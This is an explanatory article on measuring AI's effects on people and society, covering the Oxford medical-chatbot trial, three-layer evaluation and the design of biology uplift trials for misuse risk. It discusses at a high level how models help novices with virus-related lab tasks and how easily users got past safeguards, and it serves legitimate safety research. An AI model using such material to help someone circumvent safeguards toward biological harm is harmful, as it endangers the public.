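# Measuring how general-purpose AI affects people and society: uplift trials, human-interaction studies and monitoring after release

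## What these evaluations measure and why testing the model alone is not enough

A general-purpose AI model is a system that people can put to many different uses, such as the large language models (LLMs) behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers and outside testers usually evaluate such a model by giving it questions or tasks and scoring its answers. The scores measure what the model can produce, but not what people manage to do with it, how conversation with it changes their beliefs or habits, or what happens to a labour market or a news system once millions of people use it. Separate studies examine these effects, using methods taken mostly from medicine, psychology and economics. People sometimes call these studies "systemic impact evaluation", although the term also has a narrower meaning. A trial of health advice at the University of Oxford shows how far the two kinds of evidence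 can diverge.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested whether chatbots help ordinary people judge a medical problem at home. The preprint appeared in April 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten short scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case, and their combined lists became the answer key. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK to play the patient in up to two scenarios each, and randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups each had a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+.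 The fourth group, the control arm, was not given a chatbot, and its results stand for what would have happened without one. People in this group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. All participants said what kind of care they needed and which conditions led them to that choice.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models. In the table, the 40% figure for the control arm comes from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, and the other figures come from the trial.

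| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control arm | over 40% | no significant difference from people using the models |

The chatbots did not help, and control participants had 1.76 times the odds of chatbot users of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). About 43% of participants in each of the four groups chose the right course of action, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

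Part of the fall from 94.9% between the first two rows may come from the models writing longer answers when tested alone. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the key, with no penalty for wrong ones, so the scoring favoured long lists. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison between the chatbot groups and the control arm is less affected, because people wrote the answers in every group.

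### Where the exchange broke down

In the transcripts, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. Each had scored above 90% when given the full scenario, so a good deal of information was lost before the model gave any advice. Users also often left correct suggestions out of their final answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final answers were correct for 38.7% of the conditions they listed, little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

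Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One participant with a gallstone scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. One recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation.

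In one pair of transcripts, two users described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o correctly advised the user who had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" to seek emergency care. It told the other, who described a "terrible headache", that it might be a migraine and suggested resting in a dark room. Adam Mahdi, one of the study's senior researchers, told Science News that nobody knows why such a small change in wording had so large an effect. However, only the first user said that the pain came on suddenly, a clinically important detail that a doctor would have asked about.

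*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's raw complaint and the well-formed case that most tests start with. Doctors close this gap by taking a history, which is much of the work of diagnosis. In a classic outpatient study that the paper cites, the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. A test that gives the model a complete scenario leaves out this part of the work.

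### Why exams and simulated users did not predict the result

Bean and colleagues tested two ways a developer might try to catch such failures without recruiting participants. In the first, they took 236 questions on the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark that draws on medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score with the results of people who used that model on the matching scenario. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the benchmark while the people using it scored below 20%.

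The second substitute was a simulated patient. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to play someone without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and let it consult each of the three chatbots ten times per scenario, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time. The simulation also mostly failed to show which scenarios were hard for people. If simulated and human accuracy rose together point for point, the slope of one against the other would be 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action, and close to zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, and some of the intervals are wide.

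The simulated patients also varied much less than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten runs chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. A likely reason is that one model, under one set of instructions, described the case in much the same way every time, whereas human users forgot things, asked leading questions or, in one case, held back symptoms to test the chatbot. A better simulation might reproduce some of this behaviour, but its scores are weak evidence about users until someone has checked them against human results for the same task.

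### How old the result is, and what has followed

Bean and colleagues collected their data between 21 August and 14 October 2024. The three models were strong at the time but are now several generations behind those in common use, so the trial does not estimate how well people do with the chatbots of late 2026. Its lasting methodological result is that a high score for the model alone did not guarantee any benefit to its users. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would benefit.

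Larger trials have begun. Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations, lists one by Chenxi Liu's team at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, which set out to enrol 6,360 adults in mainland China between April and July 2025. Each participant read one of 48 scenarios and answered unaided, then answered again after consulting either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine. Asking twice lets the team measure how much each person improved, which the Oxford design did not allow. The entry reports no results. The team registered the trial in November 2025, after collecting the data, so the registration cannot prove that the team fixed its outcome measures in advance.

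Results depend on the users as well as the model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial with 68 medical students. Those with an LLM picked the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. The trial was small and used a handful of cases from one specialty. Still, the contrast with the Oxford results is large, plausibly because people with some training know which details to pass on and which suggestions to believe. But experts do not always benefit. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and worse than the AI did alone.

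Most other recent evidence on health chatbots leaves out what users do. Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* reports a test of a newer product, ChatGPT Health, in which the chatbot recommended care that was too slow in 51.6% of emergency scenarios. This result covers only the product's answers, and it is open to dispute even as a measure of those. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of such failures to the format of the testers' questions. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, found ten studies on symptom assessment and self-care. These relied mainly on people's own accounts of their chatbot use, and the experiments among them mostly recorded what people intended to do. The studies largely did not observe whether anyone followed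 the advice or went to a doctor.

### Three layers of evaluation

The Oxford result fits a general framework that Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, had proposed at Google DeepMind. They took the idea from safety engineering. Engineers used to assess a plant or a machine part by part and add up the risks. The method fails where people and software interact with great freedom, because every part can work as designed while the whole does harm. Weidinger and colleagues therefore sort evaluations by what they examine, in three layers that take in progressively more context:

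- Capability: the model and its technical components, examined in isolation. Most benchmarks belong here.
- Human interaction: the people who use the model or see its output, and what they achieve, believe or suffer as a result.
- Systemic impact: the larger structures around the model, such as institutions, labour markets or the natural environment.

The boundaries are gradual, and testers can work on all three layers at once.

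For misinformation, what evaluators measure changes from one layer to the next. To study capability, a tester can check a model's statements against Wikipedia or a database of facts, or run TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures how often a model repeats falsehoods common in human writing. These tests produce an error rate, which is a poor guide to whether people will be deceived. As Weidinger and colleagues point out, a fabricated video of a cat scuba diving is false but unlikely to fool anyone. To measure deception, researchers have to show the output to people and test whether they think it is genuine and whether their views shift. Such experiments can also reveal the side effects of a remedy. For example, there is evidence that labelling some items as fake makes people more inclined to believe unlabelled ones.

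The third layer includes the question of whether misinformation erodes public trust. Researchers can measure such an effect only after release, because it takes time and wide adoption to appear. They can track trust in the media across a population, or estimate how much of the material in circulation is synthetic. They can sometimes also compare places with different levels of access to an AI system, as one study cited by Weidinger and colleagues did for activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

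A result at one layer does not determine the result at the next. A model that makes fewer errors may mislead people more if they stop checking its output. A shift in opinion too small to notice in a laboratory may matter across an electorate, or other sources of information may cancel it out. *Critical human-AI use scenarios and interaction modes for societal impact evaluations* notes that findings about individuals are hard to extend to society, but argues that such studies still have a more modest use, because knowing how people react to false output helps in designing warning labels.

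### What testers have mostly measured

Few safety evaluations of generative AI looked beyond the model when a DeepMind team collected them for *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023). The team found that 85.6% assessed capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. These figures cover evaluations only up to October 2023. They also count publications rather than effort, so a trial with a thousand participants counts no more than a set of test questions.

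For *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Rauh, Marchal and colleagues searched more systematically and found the same shortage among more than 200 evaluations published up to 15 December 2023. The shortage was less severe for harms to the economy, the environment and human autonomy, which are hard to study through output alone. They explain the imbalance partly by AI practitioners' habit of using the automated benchmarks they know and prefer, and partly by announcements of new models, which mainly report capability tests.

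The closest thing to a newer count is in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). It examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders, and scored the detail of each from 0 to 3 on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Some of that difference probably comes from the search, which found outside papers because they dealt with one of the subjects. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society, reasoning that these depend on how somebody deploys a model, so their count cannot show whether the 9.1% and the 5.3% have grown. Their interviews with developers suggest why growth might be slow. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they support product adoption, affect business metrics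 or "if regulation forces us".

The framework's third layer, "systemic impact", is easy to confuse with "systemic risk", a category in the European Union's AI Act. Systemic impact refers to where an evaluator looks, while systemic risk means roughly a large-scale danger that comes with the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of models in that category have extra duties. As Reuel and colleagues note, Article 51 of the Act uses benchmarks to identify such models, so evidence about capability alone can help to decide whether a model belongs in the category. An experiment on whether a chatbot helps novices to work with a dangerous virus would bear on systemic risk in the legal sense, though it belongs to the human-interaction layer. The Stack Overflow comparison is a study of systemic impact, but few lawyers would call reduced activity on a programming forum a systemic risk.

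### The kinds of study, and why chance assignment matters

A human-interaction study is any study in which real people use a model and researchers measure the effect on them or on what they achieve. It may last ten minutes or several months.

An uplift trial is an experiment, usually randomised, that estimates how much access to a model changes what people can do, compared with a stated alternative such as internet search. This change is called uplift. The term is most common in work on weapons and hacking, where researchers fear that a model will make a malicious person more capable. *AI Safety Evaluations*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes between whether a model can provide a piece of information and whether that information would help a malicious actor. Uplift trials rest on this distinction. The Oxford study also fits the definition of an uplift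 trial, and it found negative uplift in naming conditions. If the control group had been forbidden to look anything up, the chatbots might well have appeared useful.

Post-deployment monitoring is the continuing collection and analysis of evidence about a model's use and effects after release. It captures real use, including uses nobody foresaw. As Weidinger and colleagues warn, monitoring alone rarely isolates a cause, because nobody has intervened and there may be no suitable comparison group.

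A population-level estimate gives the size of an effect across a whole market, profession or country. Researchers cannot calculate it just by multiplying the result of a small trial by the number of users. For example, a firm whose staff write faster with a model may gain an advantage, but that advantage may disappear once every firm has the model.

The strongest basis for a causal claim is the randomised controlled trial (RCT), an experiment that assigns participants by chance to a treatment or a comparison condition. Suppose a survey finds that people who ask chatbots about their symptoms end up with worse care than people who do not. The chatbots may be at fault, or the people who use them may be sicker to begin with or live further from a doctor. In an RCT, who gets the model does not depend on illness or distance, so the groups will be alike on average before the treatment starts, even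 in ways nobody thought to measure. The groups can still differ somewhat by chance, and a confidence interval indicates how much of the final difference chance could plausibly explain. If the difference is larger than that, and the researchers treated the groups alike in everything else, the treatment is the best explanation. An RCT estimates an average effect. It usually cannot show which individuals gained and which lost, because no one can observe the same person on the same occasion both with and without the model.

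### Three kinds of validity

An RCT can still mislead, and researchers sort the ways it can do so under three headings.

Construct validity is whether a study measures what it is intended to measure. The Oxford team wanted to know whether people could find the right care, and its five-point scale closely follows the real choices in the British health system. The list of conditions is a looser measure because one lucky guess makes the whole answer count as correct.

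A trial has internal validity if the treatment caused the measured effect. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they can become less comparable if frustrated users leave one group more often than another. In the Oxford trial, 101 participants dropped out after the treatment phase had begun, but each group lost between 20 and 30, which gives little cause for concern. A technical fault also left some users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 without replies, and the team replaced 98 participants. Another threat is contamination, which occurs when control participants use AI against the protocol, and a few did report relying on an LLM. Bean and colleagues kept everyone in their randomly assigned group, so strictly speaking their result is the effect of telling people to use a chatbot.

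The Oxford trial is weakest on external validity, which is whether the result holds elsewhere. Its participants were paid £2.25 to act out an illness, without the fear or pain that might make a patient more careful or less coherent. They lived in one country, the illnesses were common, and the models date from 2024. Most experiments of this kind face the same trade-off. Tight control makes the cause clearer but the setting less realistic, while a pilot in a working clinic is realistic but harder to interpret, and it exposes real patients to a system whose safety is still in doubt. Bean and colleagues recommend testing a model with people in scenarios first, and moving to more realistic conditions only once it has succeeded.

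## Turning a feared harm into a question a study can answer

No trial can directly test whether a model "could help terrorists". Researchers have to narrow the worry to a particular task, group of people and comparison, and each choice affects what the result means. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Biology was the most common subject of those studies and offers the clearest examples of these choices.

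### Describing the path and picking a step

Researchers start from a threat model, a description of who might cause the harm, by what route, and what currently stops them. For a biological weapon, the route runs from choosing an agent to producing and spreading it, and a person has to get through every step. The chance of completing the route is the product of the chances of passing each step, given that the person has passed the earlier ones. Perfect help with a step that 90% of people already pass raises the chance of completing the route by only a ninth, while perfect help with a step that 10% pass could raise it tenfold. This is a reason to test the step at which most people fail.

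Researchers may not know which step that is, or may be unable to test it safely. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used harmless materials to imitate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Their 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on separate tasks, such as growing cells and assembling DNA. Because the team supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous process, the trial cannot show whether a novice could equip a laboratory or complete a whole project.

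Desk-based tasks are cheaper and safer, and they suit threats where the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written and computational biology problems. Those with LLMs did far better than those with only the internet. In the laboratory, Hong's team found no significant difference in how many people completed the core work, although participants in both studies used many of the same models. Taken alone, each result would give a very different impression of the danger.

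A finding of no effect covers only the route that the researchers tested. If a model gives no help with a step that almost everyone fails, that is reassuring about any route that includes the step. But an attacker needs only one route that works. A person who cannot do the laboratory work might recruit someone who can, and a model might help with the recruiting. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that misuse studies have to restrict the possible routes to study anything at all, so they cannot rule out the others. Even for the tested route, the evidence is weak if the trial was too small to detect a real effect.

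### Stating the estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. Hong and colleagues based their estimand on ICH E9(R1), guidance for drug trials from an international council of regulators and drug companies. Under this guidance, researchers specify the treatments they are comparing, the population, the outcome, how they will handle events that disrupt the treatment, and the number that will summarize the comparison, such as a difference in percentages.

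*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) provides a template sentence for reporting the result, with blanks for the people and task, the kind of AI access, the effect size and its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison, the period, and the limits beyond which the claim needs more evidence. A claim that does not fit the template probably goes further than the study does. For the laboratory trial, the completed sentence might read, "Among Boston-area adults with little laboratory experience, assignment to LLMs as well as the internet lowered the share who completed three core tasks within eight weeks by 1.4 percentage points, compared with the internet alone (95% confidence interval from a fall of 9.9 points to a rise of 6.9)."

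Some participants will drop out, miss sessions or break the rules, and researchers should decide beforehand how to count them. For their main result, Hong and colleagues kept everyone in their assigned group, as the Oxford team had, and counted those who left early as not having finished. They also analysed separately the 128 people who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. For the cell-growing task, the choice mattered:

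- Among all participants, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded and 55.3% of the control arm, which narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059).
- Among regular attenders, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, which passed it (P = 0.025).

The figures for regular attenders are probably closer to what a determined person could achieve. But counting only those people weakens the protection of random assignment, because having a model may affect who keeps coming.

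Researchers also have to specify which version of the system they mean. Testing a model without its safeguards shows how much help a person could get after bypassing them, while testing the product on sale shows how much help ordinary users can get. Hong's team used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Zhang and colleagues used models with safeguards, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

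Finally, the estimand is specific to a point in time. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse users' current performance with a model and the performance they would reach after several more years of practice. A release decision may depend on later performance, but a trial can only measure current performance.

### Choosing the comparison

Internet search is the usual comparison. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, used it in trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, because it considered the internet the "most easily accessible alternative" to a model. The comparison helps measure what AI adds to information that anyone can look up. But search engines now include AI. Hong and colleagues blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the summaries on search pages, and Zhang and colleagues had control participants use a Google setting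 that omits the summaries. An internet without AI is still a useful fixed reference point, but each year it is less like the internet people ordinarily use.

A comparison with an older model shows what a new release adds. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the report that accompanied the model, describes a trial that included this comparison. Biologists with PhDs wrote a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten also had the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview.

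Also keeping an internet-only group guards against missing a large total increase made up of small ones. If each of five releases raised people's success rate by 20% over the one before, the fifth increase would look no more worrying than the first, but the success rate would be about two and a half times its original level. One of the practitioners in the study by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Anthropic avoids it in biology by measuring uplift against the tools available in 2023.

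Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it. Nobody can withdraw these models, so they are part of what an attacker already has. For a developer deciding whether to release a new model, comparing it with open-weight models is the most direct test, because it shows what the release would add. But a dangerous capability stops counting as uplift once an open model has it, so risk can grow gradually while each comparison shows little uplift. The result also depends on how much effort the researchers put into adapting the open model to the task, as a real attacker might.

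A comparison with human experts shows whether a model can stand in for scarce expertise. It does not show how much the model helped, because experts and novices differ in more than their access to AI, and researchers cannot randomly assign people to be experts. The result also depends on the conditions the experts work under. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with LLMs beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that both groups answered. The experts could use the internet, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no colleagues to consult.

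Anthropic instead compared teams with different expertise when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). Five teams of biologists, all with access to the model, designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three did not. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. This suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise, although five teams are too few to say how much.

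As AI enters ordinary tools, the right comparison increasingly depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. One practitioner reminded Paskov and colleagues that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant. A firm considering a new assistant needs a control arm in which staff keep using the AI they already have. A government needs a control arm without AI if it wants to know how far AI as a whole has changed what people can do. A trial can include both if it has enough participants.

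### Choosing the people

No one can recruit real attackers, so researchers use stand-ins and choose them based on the threat model. One of Anthropic's threat models covers people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, who might use an AI model to make a known weapon. Another covers teams with money and expert support, who might make something far worse. Hong and colleagues recruited people with at most two weeks of hands-on work in the main laboratory techniques, which is less experience than either group has.

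Critics of novice trials argue that expert uplift matters more and comes first, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. By the time novices succeed in a trial, experts may have had dangerous help for years, and a developer who waits for that result will act too late. Two past cases give the argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science. The main suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States was a senior biodefence researcher.

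The main reason to test novices is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would try to kill on a vast scale, there would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 Americans with biology doctorates. The experts would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to be equally dangerous. They may well be, if an untrained person has almost no chance, but then even a small rise in novices' chances could matter a great deal. Experts may also gain less from a model, because they can already do much of the work.

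Evidence on who gains most is mixed. Medical students did much better with an LLM in the rheumatology trial, while members of the public in the Oxford trial did not. But several experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought it helped most in areas the user knew little about. One of them cautioned that people may simply be worse at noticing errors outside their own field.

Both sides of the argument can be right, because a small improvement may be enough for an expert to finish a task that a novice still fails after improving greatly. Testing experts or people with some training makes sense for early warning, but researchers also need to test novices to estimate how many people could do harm.

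Experts are harder to study because they are scarce and expensive, and they differ so much from one another that small groups can be unequal by chance. A crossover design reduces this last problem. Each expert does one task with the model and a similar task without it, in random order, and the two results are compared. The tasks must be equally hard, and what an expert learns from the model in the first task may help with the second.

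Because experts are scarce, a safety judgement can depend on very few people. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of the tests of Mythos 5.1, objected that the tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, including only three for chemistry. According to Anthropic, two of those three found the model about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated it no better than a textbook or a simple web search.

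The description of the population should also include its skill with AI. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner may gain little from a model today but much more after six months of use. In the laboratory trial, everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before random assignment, yet 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. A determined attacker might put more effort into learning to use the model.

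### Choosing the outcome

Completing the whole task is the outcome closest to the feared harm, and the easiest to explain to whoever decides whether to release the model. But if the task is difficult, hardly anyone in either group may complete it, which leaves little to compare. Measuring intermediate steps gives more information, though progress on an easy early step may not bring the harm any closer.

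Completion rates don't show whether a model helps people finish sooner, which would give them more time for further attempts, so it is useful to measure time as well. Hong and colleagues found that LLM users succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. For participants who had not succeeded, the analysis counted time up to the end of the study. Participants worked on several tasks at once, so part of the difference may reflect how they divided their time.

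Studying written plans takes few resources and lets researchers examine steps that would be too dangerous to carry out. In the Mythos Preview trial, graders marked each virus protocol out of 96 and checked it for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. Counting failures allowed Anthropic to compare the groups even though nobody wrote a complete protocol. The drawback is that a written plan does not show whether someone could carry it out. Anthropic acknowledges that a person with a perfect protocol would still have to do laboratory work that is difficult even for experts.

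### Expressing the size of the effect

There are three common ways to compare success rates. In medical statistics, "risk" means the chance of any outcome, including a success.

- The risk difference is the success rate in the treatment arm minus the rate in the control arm.
- The risk ratio is the success rate in the treatment arm divided by the rate in the control arm.
- The odds ratio is the odds of success in the treatment arm divided by the odds in the control arm, where the odds are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail.

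In each row of this table, access to a model doubles the success rate.

| Control arm | Treatment arm | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2.0 | 2.02 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 6.6 points | 2.0 | 2.15 |
| 40% | 80% | 40 points | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The same risk ratio can mean one extra success per hundred people or forty extra, so a report should always give the two underlying rates. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare, but the gap widens as success becomes more common. Readers often mistake one for the other. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with LLMs as 4.16 times more accurate than the control group, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% in the control group and over 17% in the LLM group, a risk ratio of about 3.4.

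### Working out how many people to recruit

The number of participants depends on the success rate in the control arm (p₁), the rate in the treatment arm that the researchers want to be able to detect (p₂), and the chances of error they will accept. The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of that size if the effect is real. For 80% power and a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people in each arm is approximately:

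n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. In the laboratory trial, 6.6% of the control arm completed the core tasks. To detect a doubling to 13.2%, researchers would need:

n = 6.185 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.00436 ≈ 250

That is about 500 people in total, plus extra to allow for dropouts. This number depends heavily on the control arm's success rate. Detecting a doubling would take about 62 people per arm if 20% of controls succeeded, but about 1,825 per arm if 1% did.

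Hong and colleagues had 76 people in the control arm and 77 in the LLM arm. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and about 75 people per arm would have given 90% power to detect that difference. The planned rates came from simulations that proved far too optimistic. The team had assumed that 58.5% of controls would assemble the DNA, but only about 18% did. Outside forecasters also expected too much, predicting that 12% of controls and 27% of LLM users would complete the core tasks. At the control arm's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore worth running a pilot with real novices, large enough to give a realistic estimate of the control arm's success rate.

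A one-sided test needs fewer people than a two-sided test, but it can only detect an improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that the word "uplift" also implies improvement, whereas a treatment effect can go in either direction. The Oxford result gives researchers good reason to allow for the possibility that a model makes people do worse.

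The guidelines also recommend a significance threshold of 0.5%, instead of the usual 5%, for new claims about the effects of AI. In the example above, a one-sided test at that level would need about 473 people per arm. The stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but it also makes a trial with the same number of participants more likely to miss a real effect. In research on catastrophic misuse, missing a real effect may be worse than raising a false alarm.

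### Scoring each step

When few people finish, researchers can learn more by recording how far each person got. In the laboratory trial, nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. Counting only completions treats someone who failed at the last step the same as someone who never began.

Suppose a model doubles the odds of reaching each step of a task. If the outcome is completing the task, which 6.6% of controls do, a trial needs about 315 people per arm to detect the effect with 80% power. If the outcome is a step that half the controls reach, the trial needs about 105 per arm. An analysis that uses all the steps together can need even fewer people.

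Hong and colleagues divided four of their tasks into steps, such as starting, requesting materials, requesting the right materials and producing a usable sample. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the LLM group than of the control group reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. A few capable people can therefore put one group ahead at many steps.

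The team's ordinal regression is a better summary. It treats the steps as a ranking and estimates one odds ratio for getting further through each task. The estimated probability that LLM access helped people to progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is suggestive evidence that access helped people get further, but not that more of them finished.

The method works only if the steps are real stages on the way to the harm. It also lets researchers choose, after seeing the results, whichever division of the task favours one group. Hong's team registered one intermediate milestone for each task before the trial began, and described the finer analysis as exploratory.

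## Running an uplift trial and keeping it valid

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists about what goes wrong in running these studies, having approached 53. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, all but one of them randomised. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, which is slightly too few to detect a doubling of a 20% success rate. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide less information about the trials that developers run themselves.

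The team sorted the difficulties into nine kinds and judged how specific each is to language models. Four are familiar from other fields and can largely be handled with standard methods: designing realistic tasks, recruiting the right people, documenting the work, and applying a result to later models. Another four have precedents, but the usual remedies are no longer enough: choosing a control condition, uneven skill with AI, AI use leaking between groups, and participants' expectations. The only new problem is that the model can change during the trial without the researchers knowing.

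### The 33 guidelines, and why they avoid the word "uplift"

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines that cover a trial from its hypotheses to data sharing. The guidelines draw on medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering, and each relates to one or more of five principles: construct validity, internal validity, external validity, statistical soundness and transparency.

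Some researchers say "treatment effects" instead of "uplift" because they think the word "uplift" biases research. Researchers who expect improvement may design, analyse and report a study in ways that favour finding it. Organisations also use "uplift" to mean different things. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it for help to people who intend harm, RAND (a policy research institute) for any gain in human performance, and OpenAI for differences between versions of a model. Paskov and colleagues agree that the term is a misnomer, but keep it because people in AI policy already use it.

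Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes studies better, and following all of them is a lot of work for a small team. They are intended as a starting point for a standard.

### Registering the plan

Before a trial starts, researchers should post a dated plan in a public registry, naming the main outcome, the number of participants and the statistical test. Readers can then tell which analyses the team planned and which it added later.

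Hong and colleagues registered their laboratory trial before participants began work. They registered a detailed statistical plan later, but before the analysts learned who was in which group (unblinding). Between the two registrations, they replaced the main statistical test because the original relies on an approximation that fails when few people succeed.

The team also changed some of the criteria for success. On the second day, after many participants had failed a pipetting test that they had to pass before moving on, it added an easier standard. After the trial, it lowered the amount of virus that counted as success from 100 billion to 20 billion genome copies per millilitre, because it had supplied too little DNA for the original target to be realistic. It based the new threshold on what its own staff could achieve. The team made this change before seeing the results for each arm,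 so it could not choose the threshold to favour one of them.

A pilot can catch problems like these earlier, but it adds to work that is already slow. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States and warns that these studies can take months to plan and run. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested having AI agents try the tasks first. That may expose a broken task with little effort, but the simulated patients in the Oxford trial poorly predicted how real people would perform.

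### Ethics review

An independent ethics board approved the laboratory trial and every amendment to it. Participants gave written consent and could leave without losing pay for the time they had worked. The 33 guidelines add steps specific to AI, such as telling participants that researchers will log their conversations with the model and offering the control group access to the model afterwards.

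Research on misuse can also endanger people outside the trial, by teaching dangerous skills or by publishing them. Hong's team used unrelated, harmless materials for each task, so nobody could combine the products into something dangerous. A board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks of publication before authorising it. Two funders each had a representative on that board, and one funder, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body of AI developers. According to the paper, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

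### Measuring and levelling skill with AI

If one group happens to contain more skilled AI users, the trial may confuse their skill with the effect of the model. The guidelines therefore advise measuring skill before random assignment. Practitioners described four ways to deal with differences, each with a cost:

- Researchers can admit only people at a certain level, but the result then applies only to people like them.
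- They can train everyone, but the participants may end up more skilled than the population of interest.
- They can assign people by chance within each skill level, which balances the groups but requires a good measure of skill at the outset.
- They can adjust for skill in the analysis, but only for the aspects of it that they measured.

Hong and colleagues trained both arms, using general examples that gave no hints about the laboratory tasks. If they had trained only the LLM group, they could not have separated the effect of the training from the effect of the models. They found no clear sign that people with more LLM experience gained more in the cell-growing task, but the trial was too small to settle the question. By the guidelines' estimate, detecting a difference between subgroups takes about four times as many people as detecting the main effect.

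### Assigning people by chance

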